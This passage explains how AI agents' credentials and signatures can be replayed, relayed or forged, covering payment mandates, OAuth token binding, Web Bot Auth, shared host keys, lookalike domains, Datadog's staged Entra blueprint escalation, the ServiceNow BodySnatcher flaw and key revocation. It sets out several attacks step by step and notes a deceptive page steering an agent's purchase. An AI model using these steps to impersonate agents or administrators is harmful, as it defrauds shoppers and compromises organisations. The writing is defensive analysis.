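Replaying a payment does more harm than replaying a request for a price list, because a repeated payment costs somebody money. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which the two companies developed with Cloudflare in October 2025, use the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. Visa's protocol includes a nonce, but this protects the customer only if the merchant, or a company acting for it, rejects requests that reuse one.

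Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the user sign a mandate, a record of what the agent may buy. Suppose a user signs a mandate for one particular kettle at $40. Changing the price or the shop would invalidate the signature, but a thief could submit the same mandate again with the signature still valid, so whoever processes the payment has to record that the mandate has been used.

A broader mandate, such as one for any kettle under $40 this week, is harder to enforce. The agent might resubmit it after a failed payment, and the processor has to distinguish that retry from a second purchase. A mandate also can't show that the agent chose well. If a deceptive product page leads the agent to recommend a bad kettle and the user approves it, her signature is still genuine.

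### Tokens tied to a key or a service

OAuth tokens have similar protections. An audience restriction states which service should accept a token. DPoP ties the token to a secret key. With each request, the agent sends a freshly signed proof that covers the method, the web address, the time and the token. Mutual TLS also ties the token to a key, but the agent proves that it holds the key when it opens the encrypted connection. In ordinary TLS, the encryption used for secure websites, only the server proves its identity.

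In the table's scenario, a thief has copied a token for a calendar service, and a mail service trusts tokens from the same issuer.

| Protection | Used at the calendar service | Used at the mail service | Used with an altered body |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Audience restriction | Passes | Fails | Passes at the calendar service |
| DPoP, if he copied only the token | Fails | Fails | Fails |
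| DPoP, if he also copied a recent proof | Passes for a short time, unless the service refuses repeats | Fails | Passes for a short time at the same address |
| Mutual TLS | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An audience restriction helps prevent a dishonest service from using a token it receives at other services, but it does not protect against a thief who takes tokens from the agent's own systems, as the attackers did at Drift, because the thief can use each token at the service it was intended for.

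A DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body, so a thief who copies one could change the details of an appointment, much as with a copied Web Bot Auth signature. The service can reject proofs it has already seen or require proofs to include a nonce it issued.

Mutual TLS prevents a thief from replaying an agent's proof of identity, because the proof is valid only for the connection on which it was made. Mutual TLS is harder to use when a company such as Cloudflare sits between the agent and the service, because the agent's connection ends at Cloudflare and the service has to trust Cloudflare's report of which agent connected.

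### Relay

In a relay attack, the attacker gets the genuine agent to produce a proof in answer to a challenge meant for the attacker, then passes it on as his own. The agent makes this proof during the attack, whereas a replay reuses one that the agent made earlier for its own purposes.

Suppose the assistant reaches some shops through a proxy that decrypts and forwards its traffic, and a thief controls the proxy:

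1. The thief connects to kettles.example and claims to be the assistant.
2. The shop sends him a new nonce and asks for a signature that covers it.
3. When the assistant next tries to reach the shop, the thief passes it the shop's demand.
4. The assistant signs the nonce, the current time and the name kettles.example.
5. The thief sends the signature to the shop over his own connection.

The signature passes every check. It is a few seconds old, the shop has never seen it before, and it covers the right site and the shop's own nonce. The shop's only mistake is assuming that the assistant is at the other end of the connection. A shorter signature lifetime or a longer nonce would not help, because the assistant did make the signature.

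Including the site's name in the signature stops an easier version of the attack. A thief could wait for the assistant to visit his own website, thief.example, and ask it to sign the nonce he got from the shop. The assistant would sign the name thief.example along with the nonce, so the shop would reject the signature. To succeed, the thief has to be on the network path between the assistant and the shop, or control something that sends requests on the assistant's behalf.

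What an attacker gains by relaying an assistant's signature depends on how much of the request it covers. If it covers only the site's name, he can attach it to a request of his own. If it covers the method, the path and a digest of the body, he can deliver only the request the assistant intended, but he still receives the reply. That may be enough, because some sites check one signature and then issue a session credential instead of checking every later request. If that credential is a bearer token, the attacker can keep using it without another relay. Meunier and Major advise that a session credential should not outlast the signature behind it or permit more than the signature does.

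Tying the proof to the connection, as mutual TLS does, would stop the relay, because the assistant's connection to the thief is separate from the thief's connection to the shop. But Web Bot Auth's designers put the signature in the request so that it would stay valid when honest intermediaries forward it. It also stays valid when a thief forwards it, so the shop can't use the signature to tell a thief from an honest intermediary.

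The draft lets an intermediary add its own signature. In one example, Alice's agent signs a request, and a remote browser running on another company's servers signs it too. The site can then see that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed. Meunier and Major caution that this doesn't show that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it, and a thief could leave out the second signature.

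### One signature for many customers

A scraper who can rent an agent from a company that signs for all its customers may not need to relay anything. According to Rijo, AgentCore signs its browser traffic with the service's own key, though Amazon plans to offer separate keys for each customer. Browserbase, which runs remote browsers for agents, compares its signed identity to a passport that lets a website confirm an agent comes from a trusted source.

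When a hosting company's customers all share one signature, the signature identifies only the company. If the company has 4,000 customers and one of them is copying a shop's prices, the scraper's requests carry the same valid signature as everyone else's, so the shop can block all 4,000 customers or none. This is not impersonation as long as the shop understands that the signature identifies the host. If the shop takes the signature as proof of who the customer is, it will trust the scraper because of the host's reputation.

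Sites face this problem more often now that so many bots take instructions from people besides their owners, a change Lee describes in *The age of agents*. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes intermediaries that keep servers from seeing the user behind an agent.

One remedy is to give each customer a separate key and directory address. Singh proposes that a hosting company publish its customers' public keys while each customer keeps its own secret key. His organisation offers such a system, so he has an interest in promoting it, but it does prevent someone who breaks into the host from copying the customers' secret keys. The intruder could still publish their own key under a customer's address, so Singh also recommends a public log of changes.

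Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (November 2026) described another approach, a Hashed User ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. The shop could then block the scraper without blocking the host's other customers. The shop would still depend on the host to assign the identifiers honestly and to stop the scraper from repeatedly opening new accounts.

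Identifiers for individual users also create a privacy risk. Meunier and Major advise against signing keys tied to particular people, because websites could use the keys to track them. A hashed identifier that was the same on every site would carry the same risk, even if it didn't contain the user's name.

### A valid signature under the wrong name

A thief can register the lookalike domain assistent.example, publish his own key there and sign his requests with it. The shop's check will succeed because the owner of that domain did sign them. The shop still has to know that the real assistant uses assistant.example. Signed agent cards and verified names in the MCP registry have the same limitation.

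According to Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic*, these standards let sites validate bots without static allowlists. Sites can check signatures that way, but they still need a list or some other source of trust to decide which signers to admit. Cloudflare, for example, counts a bot's traffic as verified only after its operator has registered a key directory. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card on which a signer describes its identity and purpose, but the owner of a lookalike domain such as assistent.example could publish one too.

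Signatures are more useful for admitting known agents than for keeping bad ones out, because an operator whose domain has a bad reputation can move to a new domain. The draft contains no measures to prevent this.

A mistake in the shop's software could even let a thief use the correct name. Suppose the software saves public keys by their fingerprints and forgets which domain each one came from:

1. The thief visits under his own domain, and the software saves his key.
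2. He sends another request that gives assistant.example as the directory's address, but signs it with his own key.
3. The software finds a saved key with the right fingerprint, the signature matches, and the shop records a visit from the assistant.

The shop never fetches the directory at assistant.example, so the assistant's operator can't detect the fraud or stop it by changing keys. The draft prevents this fraud by requiring software to look up the address and the key together.

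### Adding a credential to a blueprint

A thief with the secret key needs none of these tricks, because he can sign a new request for any site, with the right time and any nonce the site requires. So could anyone who worked out the secret key from the public one. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that agents use.

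An attacker may also be able to add a key instead of stealing one. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, an agent blueprint holds the credentials for every agent made from it. In June 2026, Datadog Security Labs demonstrated what happens when someone adds another credential to the blueprint. The researchers staged the attack in two organisations of their own, a parent company and its subsidiary:

1. The attacker has taken over an employee's account at the parent company. The employee's role allows her to manage agents, so he uses her account to add a new secret to a blueprint called People Team Agents.
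2. The blueprint has no agents at the parent company. He finds the subsidiary's domain in the details of a guest account and tries the new secret there.
3. Microsoft accepts it. The subsidiary has an agent made from this blueprint, whose job is to help employees who are locked out of their accounts.
4. The attacker obtains a token for that agent and uses it to create a temporary passcode for the subsidiary's most powerful administrator.
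5. He logs in as the administrator. The passcode replaces both the password and the second factor.

The subsidiary had given a powerful permission to an agent whose credentials another organisation controlled. It had made no mistake with its own passwords or keys. Microsoft allowed the agent to reset the login of a person who held the top administrator role, although it doesn't allow agents to hold that role themselves.

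The attack starts from an account that can already manage agents, so it shows how far the damage can spread after a break-in, not that an outsider could easily get in. Datadog Security Labs compares the scenario to Midnight Blizzard, a real breach in which attackers moved between organisations through an ordinary application.

The subsidiary would have had trouble detecting the attack in advance because, according to Datadog Security Labs, an organisation using another's blueprint can't view or manage the blueprint's credentials. The parent company's log records the new secret when it is added, but the subsidiary's log shows it only after someone has used it to log in. The safest course is to create a local copy of the blueprint, which keeps the credentials inside the organisation. If the publisher won't allow that, the customer can at least refuse to give the agent permission to reset logins.

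### BodySnatcher

In 2025, the security company AppOmni discovered a flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle IT requests and other office work. The flaw, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), let an attacker act as an employee without stealing anything from that employee.

ServiceNow let outside chatbots and agents send messages to its own virtual agent. Two checks on these messages failed:

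- The outside program had to present a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to all its customers. Knowing it didn't show which program, or even which company, was calling.
- ServiceNow then decided which employee the message came from by looking at an email address in the message, which anyone could have put there.

An attacker who knew the shared secret and an administrator's email address could give instructions as that administrator, without a password or second factor. In AppOmni's demonstration, the researcher had one of ServiceNow's AI agents create a new administrator account. In October 2025, ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts, and AppOmni published the details in January 2026. ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

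This is a clear case of impersonation because ServiceNow's records would have attributed the new account to the real administrator. Preventing it required a separate secret for each customer and proof of each employee's identity before the platform linked them to a chat. A short-lived token or a nonce would not have prevented it.

### Replacing and revoking keys

Web Bot Auth makes routine key changes easy. The operator publishes a new public key next to the old one, starts signing with the new key and then removes the old one. Websites recognise the operator by the address of its key directory, so the operator keeps its reputation when the key changes.

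A stolen key is harder to deal with, because the protocol has no way to alert websites to the theft. The operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait for each site to fetch a new copy of the directory. The draft's example directory lets sites keep a copy for a day.

Suppose a thief steals the assistant's key on Monday morning, and the operator notices and removes it from the directory at noon. A shop that saved the directory at 11:59 may accept the thief's signatures until 11:59 on Tuesday. Singh's software specifies that sites should keep a copy for only five minutes, and a shop that did so would stop accepting the signatures by 12:04. Sites would have to download the directory more often, although they can check whether it has changed before fetching it again.

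Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that works faster than removing the key. Short lifetimes help against a thief who has copied some signatures, but hardly at all against one who has the key, because he can make a new signature every minute until the shop stops accepting the key.

The draft forbids sites from discarding a saved key just because they can't reach the directory, since an outage at the operator would otherwise lock its agents out everywhere. But this rule means a thief who could keep the directory offline might delay sites from finding out that the operator had removed the stolen key.

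In Datadog's scenario, replacing the blueprint's original secret would not stop the attacker, because his secret is separate and would still work. The parent company has to list all the blueprint's credentials and delete any it doesn't recognise. The subsidiary can disable the agent without waiting for the parent company, but it also has to deal with the access the attacker has already obtained. His tokens last about an hour and the administrator's temporary passcode lasts eight hours, but any new accounts he created as administrator would remain until somebody found them.
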